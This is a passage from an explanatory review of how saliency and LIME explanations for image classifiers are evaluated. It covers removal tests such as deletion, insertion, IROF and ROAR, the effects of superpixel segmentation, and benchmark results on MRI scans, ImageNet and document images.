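The IROF score is the area *over* this curve, averaged over all images, so higher is better. For the four regions above, the correct order gives retained shares of 1, 0.33, 0, 0 and 0. The area under this curve is 0.21, so the IROF score is 0.79. Dividing by the original score stops images with high original scores from dominating the average. Readers may want to check which area a paper reports, because Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give a formula for the area under the curve but describe higher values as better.

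Working with regions also changes what counts as a good explanation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a method may do well on deletion by finding the few pixels that disturb the network most, yet do badly on IROF because it misses the important regions. That paper uses about 100 superpixels per image, so IROF also needs far fewer runs of the network than removing pixels one by one. However, IROF adds another arbitrary choice, since a different segmentation gives different regions and may change the score.

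### Hidden pixels and unfamiliar images

Covering a duck's head with a grey square produces an image unlike the whole photographs the classifier was trained on. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. If the classifier's score for "duck" falls, it may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of image.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose their fills with this in mind. A classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas "balloon", so they start insertion from a heavily blurred image, which avoids sharp edges and gives every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contains. They say that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", but the pixels whose removal fools a classifier fastest may not be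 the ones it relied on in the original photograph.

In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a network gave an aerial photograph of farmland a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When they blacked out part of the farmland, the probability rose to 0.99. Subtracting the new value from the old one gives the hidden farmland an importance of −0.09, as if it were evidence against farmland. With most of the image blacked out, the probability was still 0.38.

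Farmland also contains many similar fields, so the classifier can still recognize it from the fields that remain when others are hidden. In another of their examples, removing the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest left the probability at 0.98, and removing half left it at 0.64. This slow fall counts against the explanation even if it marks the right fields. Klotz and colleagues suggest removing the least important pixels first. If the explanation is good, the score should then stay high for as long as possible.

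The pattern of hidden pixels matters as well as their colour. RISE hides large soft-edged patches because Petsiuk and colleagues feared that masking pixels independently would sharply change the classifier's confidence for little reason. Removing pixels in the order given by a gradient map is much like masking them independently, because the map's brightest pixels are scattered over the image. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues say that methods with such scattered maps will usually outperform the others. They advise using deletion only to compare methods whose maps look alike.

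They also measured the effect of the fill. For 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, they repeated six faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill, then compared the resulting rankings of nine explanation methods and three dummy maps. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of methods and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. For pixel deletion, τ was below 0.2 for some pairs of fills, so the rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of the pairs. Someone who chose white instead of black could have recommended a different method. The fill mattered much less in a test that removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, where τ was always above 0.85.

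Removal tests may also favour explanation methods that work by hiding regions. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, for example, measures how much the score falls when each region turns grey. If a deletion test uses the same regions and the same grey, no other method can achieve a larger fall in the first step, because the grey-square method has already ranked every region by that fall. This is fine if we want to know how the classifier responds to grey squares, but the test isn't independent evidence that the explanation is right, since the method and the test would share any error that the grey squares cause.

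### Retraining, inpainting and training with gaps

One reply is to train a new classifier on the altered images. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the pixels ranked most important with a fixed colour, and trains a new network on the results. It repeats this with several different fractions of the pixels removed. If the explanation marked useful pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original, and also less accurate than a network retrained after random pixels were removed. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity alone can't explain the loss of accuracy.

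The drawback is that ROAR tests a different network from the original classifier. If we hide the head in every duck photograph, a new network may learn to recognise ducks by their feet and lose hardly any accuracy. Under ROAR, the head would then seem to matter little, although it contributed 0.6 of the original classifier's 0.9. The new network can also learn to recognise ducks by the shape of the gaps if they always have the outline of a duck's head.

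ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Nishankar and colleagues timed Grad-CAM at 26.5 milliseconds per image and the sliding square at 11 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images once would take about nine hours with Grad-CAM and 163 days with the sliding square. Comparing ten methods at five removal levels would then require training 50 new networks. Nishankar and colleagues list ROAR as covering only gradient methods on convolutional networks.

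Inpainting, which uses a second network to fill the gap with something realistic, leaves the original classifier unchanged. But the inpainting network may restore the evidence. Given a headless duck, it may well paint a new head, so the duck score returns to 0.9 and the head's importance appears to be zero. The easier it is to predict the missing part from its surroundings, the less important that part will seem. A poor inpainting network leaves smears as unlike the classifier's training images as a grey patch is, so we also have to check the second network.

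Hiding random parts of the images when the classifier is first trained also keeps the altered images in distribution, and it takes one training run instead of dozens. The same network can then be explained and tested. This doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use. As with Hide-and-Seek, it changes what the classifier learns, so the explanation is easier to test but describes a different network from one trained on intact images.

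### Brain scans on which the tests disagree

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) scored the same explanations with masks and with removal tests. Akter and colleagues used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three kinds of brain tumour. Experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. The team trained one ResNet-50 in the usual way and another with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards the network if its Grad-CAM map moves along with the image when the image is flipped or cropped, and does not use the tumour outlines. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient appeared in both training and test data.

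| Measure | Usual training | With CGC | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Relevance mass inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

After CGC, the maps agreed better with the tumour outlines for all three kinds of tumour. In the removal tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between the five groups, which was 0.06 to 0.07. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness. They don't claim that CGC made the explanations less faithful, and their figures wouldn't support that claim.

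The results for each kind of tumour conflict too. For meningiomas, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) while IROF improved (0.44 to 0.53). For gliomas, insertion improved (0.81 to 0.92) while IROF got worse (0.42 to 0.39). With the usual training, only 7.13% of the maps for pituitary tumours peaked inside the tumour, the lowest share of the three, yet their IROF score of 0.91 was by far the highest.

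One explanation is that the network uses something outside the pituitary tumour and the maps show this correctly. Another is that it rarely predicts "pituitary" for a damaged scan, whichever part is missing. A network with three classes must divide its probability among them even when the scan is nearly blank. The meningioma scores also support the second explanation. With the usual training, insertion was 0.96 and deletion 0.69, so the probability of "meningioma" stayed high through most of both tests. If the network usually predicts "meningioma" for damaged scans, insertion scores will be too favourable for explanations of meningiomas, and deletion scores will be too favourable for explanations of the other tumours.

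There is independent evidence that a correct map of these scans could miss the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumours. They suspect that this shortcut comes from how radiologists chose which slices to include. Nobody can therefore assume that the tumour outline is the right answer, although this doesn't prove that Akter and colleagues' networks used the shortcut.

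The study has three further limits. CGC changes the network as well as its maps, so a different deletion score may come from a change in how the network reacts to missing pixels. Akter and colleagues used only one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed. They also did not measure whether the maps had become more consistent under flipping and cropping, which is what CGC trains for.

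### Do localisation and faithfulness scores rank methods alike?

The benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026 is much broader. It covers 13 explanation methods and eight networks, and uses the same 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S throughout. Eleven of the methods work on all eight networks. They measured localisation using the pointing game with bounding boxes, in which a random point succeeds 61% of the time.

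They measured faithfulness with two metrics related to deletion. Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and calculates the correlation between the fall in the class score and the total importance of the hidden pixels. Faithfulness Estimate hides pixels in order of importance, 448 at a time, and makes a similar calculation for each batch. For both metrics, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

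Faithfulness Correlation did not separate the methods. The averages for every method and network were between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.22 to 0.25. A statistical test gave p = 0.57, so differences of this size would be unsurprising if all the methods were equally good. The settings may partly explain this, since each repetition hid only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, and hiding less than half a per cent of a photograph seldom changes the network's output much. Nishankar and colleagues used a toolkit's default for the number of pixels and cut the repetitions from 100 to 20, and they limit their conclusion to this setup.

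Faithfulness Estimate shows larger differences. These are the averages of the published scores over the eight networks, where VarGrad, GradientSHAP and Input×Gradient are further gradient methods:

| Method | Pointing game | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| VarGrad | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Sliding square | 0.84 | 0.08 |
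| GradientSHAP | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns. LIME is third in the pointing game and last in faithfulness, while plain gradients are second to last in the pointing game and first in faithfulness. The rank correlation between the columns is about −0.4. With only eleven methods, a value like that can easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that good localisation harms faithfulness. But the benchmark results don't support using one score in place of the other.

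The results in the faithfulness column are themselves uncertain. After a correction for testing five measures at once, the differences between methods fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Grad-CAM had the highest Faithfulness Estimate on ResNet-50 (0.229) but scored −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a newer network. The pointing game separates the methods clearly, but its rankings also vary between networks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35.

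The table offers mixed evidence on whether removal tests favour methods that hide regions. RISE and the sliding square both hide regions and rank second and third in faithfulness, which fits such a bias. But LIME also hides regions and ranks last, and plain gradients rank first without hiding anything.

### Testing the tests

A test of explanations should at least give low scores to maps that explain nothing. In their study of 14 measures, Stassin and colleagues therefore included three dummy maps that are made without the classifier: random noise, an edge filter, and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image. They scored these dummies and nine real methods on 2,000 photographs each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

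No faithfulness measure put all three dummies near the bottom for every network and dataset. With ResNet-50, both pixel deletion and patch deletion ranked random noise highly. Patch deletion's rankings barely changed with the fill, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. Another measure, which checks whether the probability rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

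The central spot's successes are easier to justify than the random map's. Most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the middle, so hiding the middle first often does remove what the classifier uses. A random map has no information about where the subject is, but removing pixels or patches all over an image probably damages it faster than removing one compact area, and the test counts this damage as evidence for the explanation.

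Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrowed a check from psychological testing. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods and asked how far the judges agreed. Krippendorff's α, their measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rankings would give. They applied it to a localisation test on mosaics of four ImageNet photographs, two of which show the target class. The score is the share of positive importance that falls on those two. Over 10,000 mosaics, α was 0.71 with ResNet-50. With VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6 even on easier sets of images.

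An α of 0.71 means that the ranking of methods on one mosaic is a fair guide to the ranking on the next, but the ranking could still be wrong. Fresz and colleagues note that an explanation marking a single pixel could get a perfect score, and it could do so on every mosaic. They did not test the reliability of deletion, insertion or IROF.

A removal test measures how one classifier responds when specific pixels are replaced with a specific fill in a specific order. Unlike comparison with a mask, it can show that the classifier responds to the water or ignores the duck's feet. But covering the duck's head with a grey patch can give a different result from covering it with painted reeds, so a claim that one explanation is more faithful than another should name the fill and the size of the regions. The claim is more convincing if the ranking holds across several fills, as Stassin and colleagues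 recommend checking, and if the same test ranks random noise last.

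## How does the choice of superpixels limit what an explanation can show?

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If a duck's head and the reeds behind it share a superpixel, the explanation marks both or neither, even if the classifier uses only the head. A separate segmentation algorithm computes the superpixels without using the classifier, so the regions an explanation can mark are fixed before LIME runs the classifier.

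### How LIME computes its numbers

LIME first divides the image into d superpixels. It then makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. For each copy it flips a coin for every superpixel j and sets z_j to 1 if the superpixel stays visible and to 0 if it disappears. A pixel in superpixel j gets the value

new value = z_j × original value + (1 − z_j) × replacement value.

By default, the replacement is the superpixel's own average colour. The user can instead choose one colour, such as black, for all hidden superpixels.

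The classifier scores each copy, and LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. If v is the share of superpixels still visible, then

weight = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 × 0.25²)).

A copy with 90% of its superpixels visible gets a weight of 0.98, one with half of them 0.50, and one with 10% only 0.02. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the visible superpixels:

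predicted score = b + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2 + … + β_d z_d.

It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum over all copies of weight × (score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients).

The last term discourages large coefficients and has little effect at the default λ = 1. The coefficient β_j is the importance of superpixel j. Users typically see a picture highlighting the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

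Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure cannot explain some classifiers. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the tint of the whole picture, which no list of present and absent superpixels can express.

### Classifiers for which the right coefficients are known

For very simple classifiers, LIME's explanation can be derived mathematically. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui) proves that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and gives a formula for those values. It also proves that if a classifier is the sum of two simpler ones, its LIME explanation is the sum of their explanations. For the duck classifier, LIME therefore correctly gives 0.6 to the head and 0.3 to the water, provided that each has its own superpixel.

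It goes wrong when the segmentation cuts a feature into pieces. Garreau and Mardaoui study a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement colour. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each of them gets about

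1 / 2^(p − 1).

This is because showing one piece changes the detector's answer only if the other p − 1 pieces are also visible, and each is visible in only half of the copies. Tests on handwritten digits matched the formula closely. The size of the pieces doesn't matter, so the coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second superpixel.

Suppose that the duck classifier needs to see the whole head before it adds 0.6. The coefficients then depend on how many superpixels the head covers:

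| Superpixels covering the head | Coefficient of each | Sum over the head | Coefficient of the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the head is split into three pieces, LIME ranks the water above each of them, although the whole head contributes twice as much to the score as the water. Every row uses the same classifier and photograph.

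Garreau and Mardaoui also solve the case of a linear classifier, which has a fixed weight for each pixel. The coefficient of a superpixel is then

sum over its pixels of weight × (original value − replacement value).

Under this formula, the default replacement, a superpixel's average colour, can give a coefficient of 0 to a superpixel that adds to the score. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to every pixel of a pond, and the pond's superpixel has four pixels with the values 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The pond adds 0.28 to the score, and its coefficient is also 0.28 when black is the replacement. With the average colour, 0.7, the four differences are −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, so the coefficient is 0. The segmentation algorithm groups pixels of similar colour, and the more even a region's colour is, the less the region changes when its average colour replaces it.

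Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show a similar effect in a real network. They divided a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, into 84 superpixels. With black as the replacement, the scores of the altered copies covered the whole range. With the average colours, most of the scores stayed high, which left LIME little variation to explain. The drawback of black is that a region that is already black gets a coefficient of 0.

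These exact results are only a rough guide to deep networks. If a network responds smoothly, LIME's coefficients should resemble the sums of Integrated Gradients over each superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels from each calculation on 1,000 images per network. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10, the intersection over union (IoU) of the two lists was 0.99. For Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs it was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice.

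### How SLIC and Quickshift draw the regions

SLIC, short for "simple linear iterative clustering", starts from a regular grid of centres. For an image of N pixels and k desired superpixels, the centres are S = √(N/k) pixels apart. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with 49 superpixels therefore has a centre every 32 pixels. The algorithm moves each centre slightly, away from edges, and assigns every pixel to the nearest centre according to

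distance = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the image, and m sets how much position counts. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment until little changes. A large m gives compact, nearly square superpixels, while a small m lets them follow colour edges.

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, treats each pixel as a point in a space of colour and position. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. The user can't set the number of superpixels directly, but allowing longer links produces fewer. For a photograph of a hyena, Rashid and colleagues got 50 superpixels with a maximum link length of 8.7 and 200 with a maximum of 3.6.

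Neither algorithm recognizes objects. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), image noise or an object that partly covers another can badly distort LIME's superpixels. *LIMEcraft* therefore lets users draw the regions themselves. This helps users who already suspect a particular region, but a shortcut that nobody thinks to outline will not get its own region.

Superpixel algorithms are also evaluated against a ground truth. Achanta, Lucchi and colleagues (2010), in *SLIC Superpixels*, tested SLIC on the Berkeley Segmentation Data Set, photographs in which several people drew the boundaries between regions. Its later version, BSDS500, has 500 photographs. Neubert and Protzel, in *Superpixel Benchmark and Comparison*, describe the two usual measures on this dataset. Boundary recall is the share of the hand-drawn boundaries that superpixel boundaries follow. Under-segmentation error measures how far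 superpixels spill over those boundaries. The software documentation *Superpixel Benchmark* calls this "leakage" and lists two ways to compute it.

A good result on BSDS500 shows that superpixels follow the boundaries people see, but an explanation needs boundaries between what the classifier uses and what it ignores. A person may outline a duck without drawing a line across its neck, because the head and body belong to the same animal. A superpixel that covers the whole duck then has no leakage, but it can't show that a classifier uses only the head.

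### The highest score a segmentation allows

When a superpixel crosses the edge of an object, no explanation built on it can match the object's mask exactly. Suppose an object of 1,000 pixels lies in three superpixels:

| Superpixel | Total pixels | Object pixels | Background pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| B | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 800 |

An explanation that marks only A has an IoU of 600/1000 = 0.60. Marking A and B covers 900 object pixels and 200 background pixels, so the IoU is 900/1200 = 0.75. Marking all three gives 1000/2000 = 0.50, and every other choice scores lower than that. No explanation made from these superpixels can therefore score above 0.75, whatever the classifier or the explanation method.

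The ceiling is easy to compute for any image. Adding a superpixel improves the IoU only if the superpixel's ratio of object pixels to background pixels is higher than the current IoU. B's ratio is 300/200 = 1.5, so adding it raises the IoU from 0.60 to 0.75. C's ratio is 100/800 = 0.125, so adding it would then lower the IoU. Anyone who reports the IoU of a superpixel explanation should also report the ceiling, since 0.60 out of a possible 0.75 is a different result from 0.60 out of 1.

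Other scores have different limits. Relevance mass can still reach 1, because an explanation can put all its importance on A. Pixel average precision can't exceed 0.90 in this example. The pointing game uses the single highest pixel, but all pixels in the top superpixel are tied. If B ranks first and the software picks one of its pixels at random, the explanation scores a hit 60% of the time.

Smaller superpixels raise the highest IoU an explanation can reach. If the 100 object pixels in C had their own superpixel, the best IoU would be 1000/1200 = 0.83, and if every pixel were its own superpixel, it would be 1. But LIME works less well with many superpixels. It is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour close to the original image, yet it randomly hides about half of the superpixels in almost every copy. With 50 superpixels, the chance that at least 45 stay visible in a given copy is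 about two in a billion, so a run of 1,000 copies will practically never include such a copy.

Rashid and colleagues show the consequences for their image of a hyena, which a ResNet-50 recognised with a probability of 99.46%. They replaced superpixels with average colours and averaged ten runs. With 50 superpixels, the scores of the copies varied enough for LIME to pick out the important regions. As the number rose to 200, the scores became more alike and the coefficients shrank until they hardly differed, which made the finer explanation less informative.

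One proposal is to sample every possible number of visible superpixels equally often. A correction then restores each number's original share of the total weight, so the regression still mostly describes images with about half their superpixels hidden, but its estimates should vary less from run to run. In Garreau and Mardaoui's proof, the number of altered copies of the image that guarantees stable coefficients grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. LIME needs far fewer copies in practice, but the proof shows why a finer segmentation requires more of them.

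### A shortcut in scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, published in September 2026, shows how superpixels can hide a shortcut. It uses RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale document scans in 16 classes such as letters, emails and invoices. Many scans carry an identification code typical of their class. According to earlier research cited in the paper, classifiers often rely on these codes, which affects 25–50% of predictions, and covering the codes reduces accuracy substantially. The same research found that ordinary LIME explanations do not reveal this reliance.

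The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the whole training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confused. They ran LIME with SLIC superpixels, Quickshift superpixels, a plain grid, the boxes that a text-recognition program draws around pieces of text, and those boxes combined with a grid for the rest of the page. They hid regions by turning them black.

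They measured consistency as the average rank correlation between repeated LIME runs on the same image. The fit, R², is the share of the variation in the class score that LIME's linear model accounts for. They also ran insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better:

| Regions | Consistency | Fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
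| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
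| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These values are from the paper's table. Some deletion scores are different in the paper's text, such as the score for the 4 × 4 grid, which is 0.126 in the table but 0.389 in the text.

Using text boxes alone as regions gave the best insertion and deletion results, and the paper concludes that regions should follow the structure of a document. That structure explains only part of their success. The 4 × 4 grid ignores the text, yet it was the most consistent of all and beat both kinds of superpixels on everything except deletion. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has few coefficients to estimate. Consistency fell steadily as the grids around the text boxes became finer, and the three finest grids were less consistent than SLIC.

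The removal scores are also hard to compare across segmentations. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region reduced insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and made deletion more than ten times worse. Perhaps the version with only text boxes never blackens the paper between them, in which case the network sees quite different images in the two versions. With Quickshift, both scores are tiny, so the class score must have been low during most of the insertion and deletion tests, and the good deletion score is little evidence that the regions are in the right order.

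The researchers then looked at the identification codes in 60 images. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked the code among the top five in only 5 of those 15 images. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. Someone who looked only at the five highlighted superpixels would have missed the shortcut in those 10 images.

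This comparison favours the text boxes, because the 15 images are the ones on which the text boxes ranked the code first. The sample therefore excludes any image where SLIC found the code and the text boxes did not. The researchers also did not cover only the code in each image and measure how far the class score fell, which would have shown whether the network relied on the code there. The earlier findings make it plausible that it did. Text boxes also suit this shortcut particularly well because it is text, and they would miss a stain or a stamp that the text-recognition program didn't box.

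The paper argues that SLIC fails because it merges the code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's importance. The result for shape detectors suggests that the cause is instead splitting the code. A superpixel that contains the whole code should get the full coefficient no matter how much blank paper it includes, but if the code is cut into four pieces, each should get only an eighth of that. A real network may not behave like a shape detector, however. In one of the paper's examples, SLIC divided the code among several superpixels and they still ranked high.

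### Does segmentation matter more than the method?

LIME differs from similar methods partly in the formula it uses to turn the classifier's scores into importance numbers, and papers that introduce a new method usually concentrate on this formula. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested how much the formula matters by recombining the steps of several methods in more than 300 ways. They ran every combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, for a total of almost a billion network runs.

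Their score comes from a removal test and uses no annotation. The test removes pixels in order from least to most important, then is repeated in the reverse order. The score is the average class probability in the first run minus the average in the second. The table below gives the results in per cent for four of the five formulas. They tested the fifth with only some of the sampling methods, so its averages are not comparable.

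| Regions | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 7 × 7 grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

PDA takes the original score minus the average score when a region is hidden, RISE takes the average score when the region is visible, and SHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. Within each row, the formulas differ by at most 1.3 points. Without smoothing, replacing the grid with SLIC, which also had about 49 regions, adds 2.2 to 2.9 points. A paper that compares LIME on superpixels with RISE on a grid may therefore mostly be measuring the difference in regions.

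Smoothing gives each pixel a weighted average of the scores of nearby regions. It improved every combination, but the smoothed map still contains only about 49 separate measurements. Part of the gain may come from the order in which the test removes pixels. Without smoothing, all pixels in a region are tied, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order. Smoothing breaks these ties and lets the test start at the centre of an important region and work outwards.

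The number of altered copies mattered even more than the regions. When coin flips decided which regions to hide, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. Fifty copies are just enough to determine 49 coefficients and a constant, which leaves no extra copies to average out chance variation. Pihlgren and Främling also tried copies with almost everything or almost nothing hidden, but LIME scored only 15.6 with 400 of these. Staying close to the original image, LIME's original aim, was therefore no advantage in this test.

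Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found much larger differences, but they scored explanations against human marks. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in pictures of blood cells, where it reached 96.4% accuracy. They then selected 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of the disease and had that sign marked by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they computed the IoU between the marked area and LIME's most important superpixel:

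| Segmentation algorithm | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Felzenszwalb's algorithm joins similar neighbouring pixels into regions of very uneven size. Compact-Watershed treats edges as ridges in a landscape and floods it from evenly spread starting points. The network is the same in every row, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.98 can't be due to the network learning to look at the parasite. Schallner and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings to maximise this score, and that tuning selects superpixels of about the same size and shape as the marked areas.

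An average of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. The expert boxes for Open Images overlapped by only 88% on average, and boxes are much easier to reproduce than the outline of a parasite. Counting background pixels that both pictures leave unmarked would give values this high, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell whether it included them. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact-Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, and they recommend that experts in each field check which algorithm suits their images.

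### Segments in the shape of objects

Recent segmentation networks can outline whole objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaced LIME's superpixels with segments from Segment Anything (SAM), a network trained on a very large image collection to outline whatever is in a picture. It compared SAM with four older segmentation algorithms on 100 selected photographs, using the EfficientNetB4 classifier and about 21 segments per image.

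SAM's segments did much better in one important test, where removing the highlighted segments changed the classifier's prediction for 72 of the 100 photographs, compared with 39 for SLIC and 33 for Quickshift. Three newer versions of LIME gave nearly the same results (74 for SAM and 39 or 40 for SLIC), which again suggests that segmentation matters more than the method. But SAM's explanations were somewhat larger, and removing a whole object tends to change the prediction. When Knab and colleagues kept only the highlighted segments, the prediction stayed the same for 77 photographs with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with a watershed algorithm, so SAM had no clear advantage. With plain LIME, SAM also did worse than SLIC when they removed segments one by one (1.12 compared with 0.81, where lower is better).

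Eighty-seven participants gave the new explanations an average rating of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 for the best of the older algorithms. They judged how well an explanation suited the predicted class, so the ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible. A segment that follows the outline of a dog looks sensible whether the classifier used the whole dog or only its face.

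Such segments also raise localisation scores by construction. Knab and colleagues note that SAM tends to turn a known object into a single segment, and then the ceiling on the IoU is close to 1. The 100-pixel photograph used earlier, with 5 pixels of head, 15 of the rest of the duck and 15 of water, shows the effect:

| Regions | LIME's numbers | IoU of the top region with the duck | Relevance mass |
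|---|---|---|---|
| Head, rest of the duck, water | 0.6, 0, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Whole duck, water | 0.6, 0.3 | 1 | 0.73 |

Each pixel here receives its region's full value. The explanation with the separate head is more accurate because it shows that the feet contribute nothing, but it scores far lower on both measures. The whole-duck explanation correctly shows that hiding the duck lowers the classifier's score by 0.6, but it doesn't show which part of the duck the classifier depends on.

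Knab and colleagues partly address this by letting the user split the most important segments into smaller parts, such as the doors and windscreen of a car, and run LIME again. Their main experiments use only whole segments, and the parts are still the ones that SAM recognises. SAM might well outline a duck's head, but it is less likely to outline a patch of texture that a classifier uses and people have no name for.

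Small shortcuts are especially easy to miss because the procedure discards every segment of fewer than 500 pixels, about the area of a 22-by-22 square, and gives its pixels to the nearest remaining segment. The source tag on PASCAL VOC's horse photographs could lose its own segment this way. If the tag were merged into the horse's segment, hiding that segment would hide both, and LIME would correctly identify the segment as important. The highlighted region would match the horse's mask almost perfectly even if the classifier had used only the tag.

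A researcher can measure how much of a localisation score comes from the segments by keeping them fixed, shuffling LIME's weights among them at random, and computing the score again. If one of 21 segments fits the duck exactly, the top segment would match the duck's mask perfectly in about one of every 21 shuffles. With a hundred small superpixels, none covering more than a fraction of the duck, it never would. Only the improvement over the shuffled score can count in favour of the explanation method.

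## Can people mark the right explanation?

Annotators of the standard datasets marked where the objects were. Researchers can instead ask people which part of a photograph shows that it contains a duck. Many people would probably choose the head, which the duck classifier also mainly uses, so their marks might be a better reference than an outline of the duck. The part positions in CUB can't replace these marks, because they give the location of the beak but not its importance.

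### Drawing, sharpening and looking

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, gave ten people 100 ImageNet photographs on a tablet. Using a stylus, each person circled the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. These criteria can select different areas, since the head may be the most important part of a duck, but most people would still recognise the duck with its head hidden.

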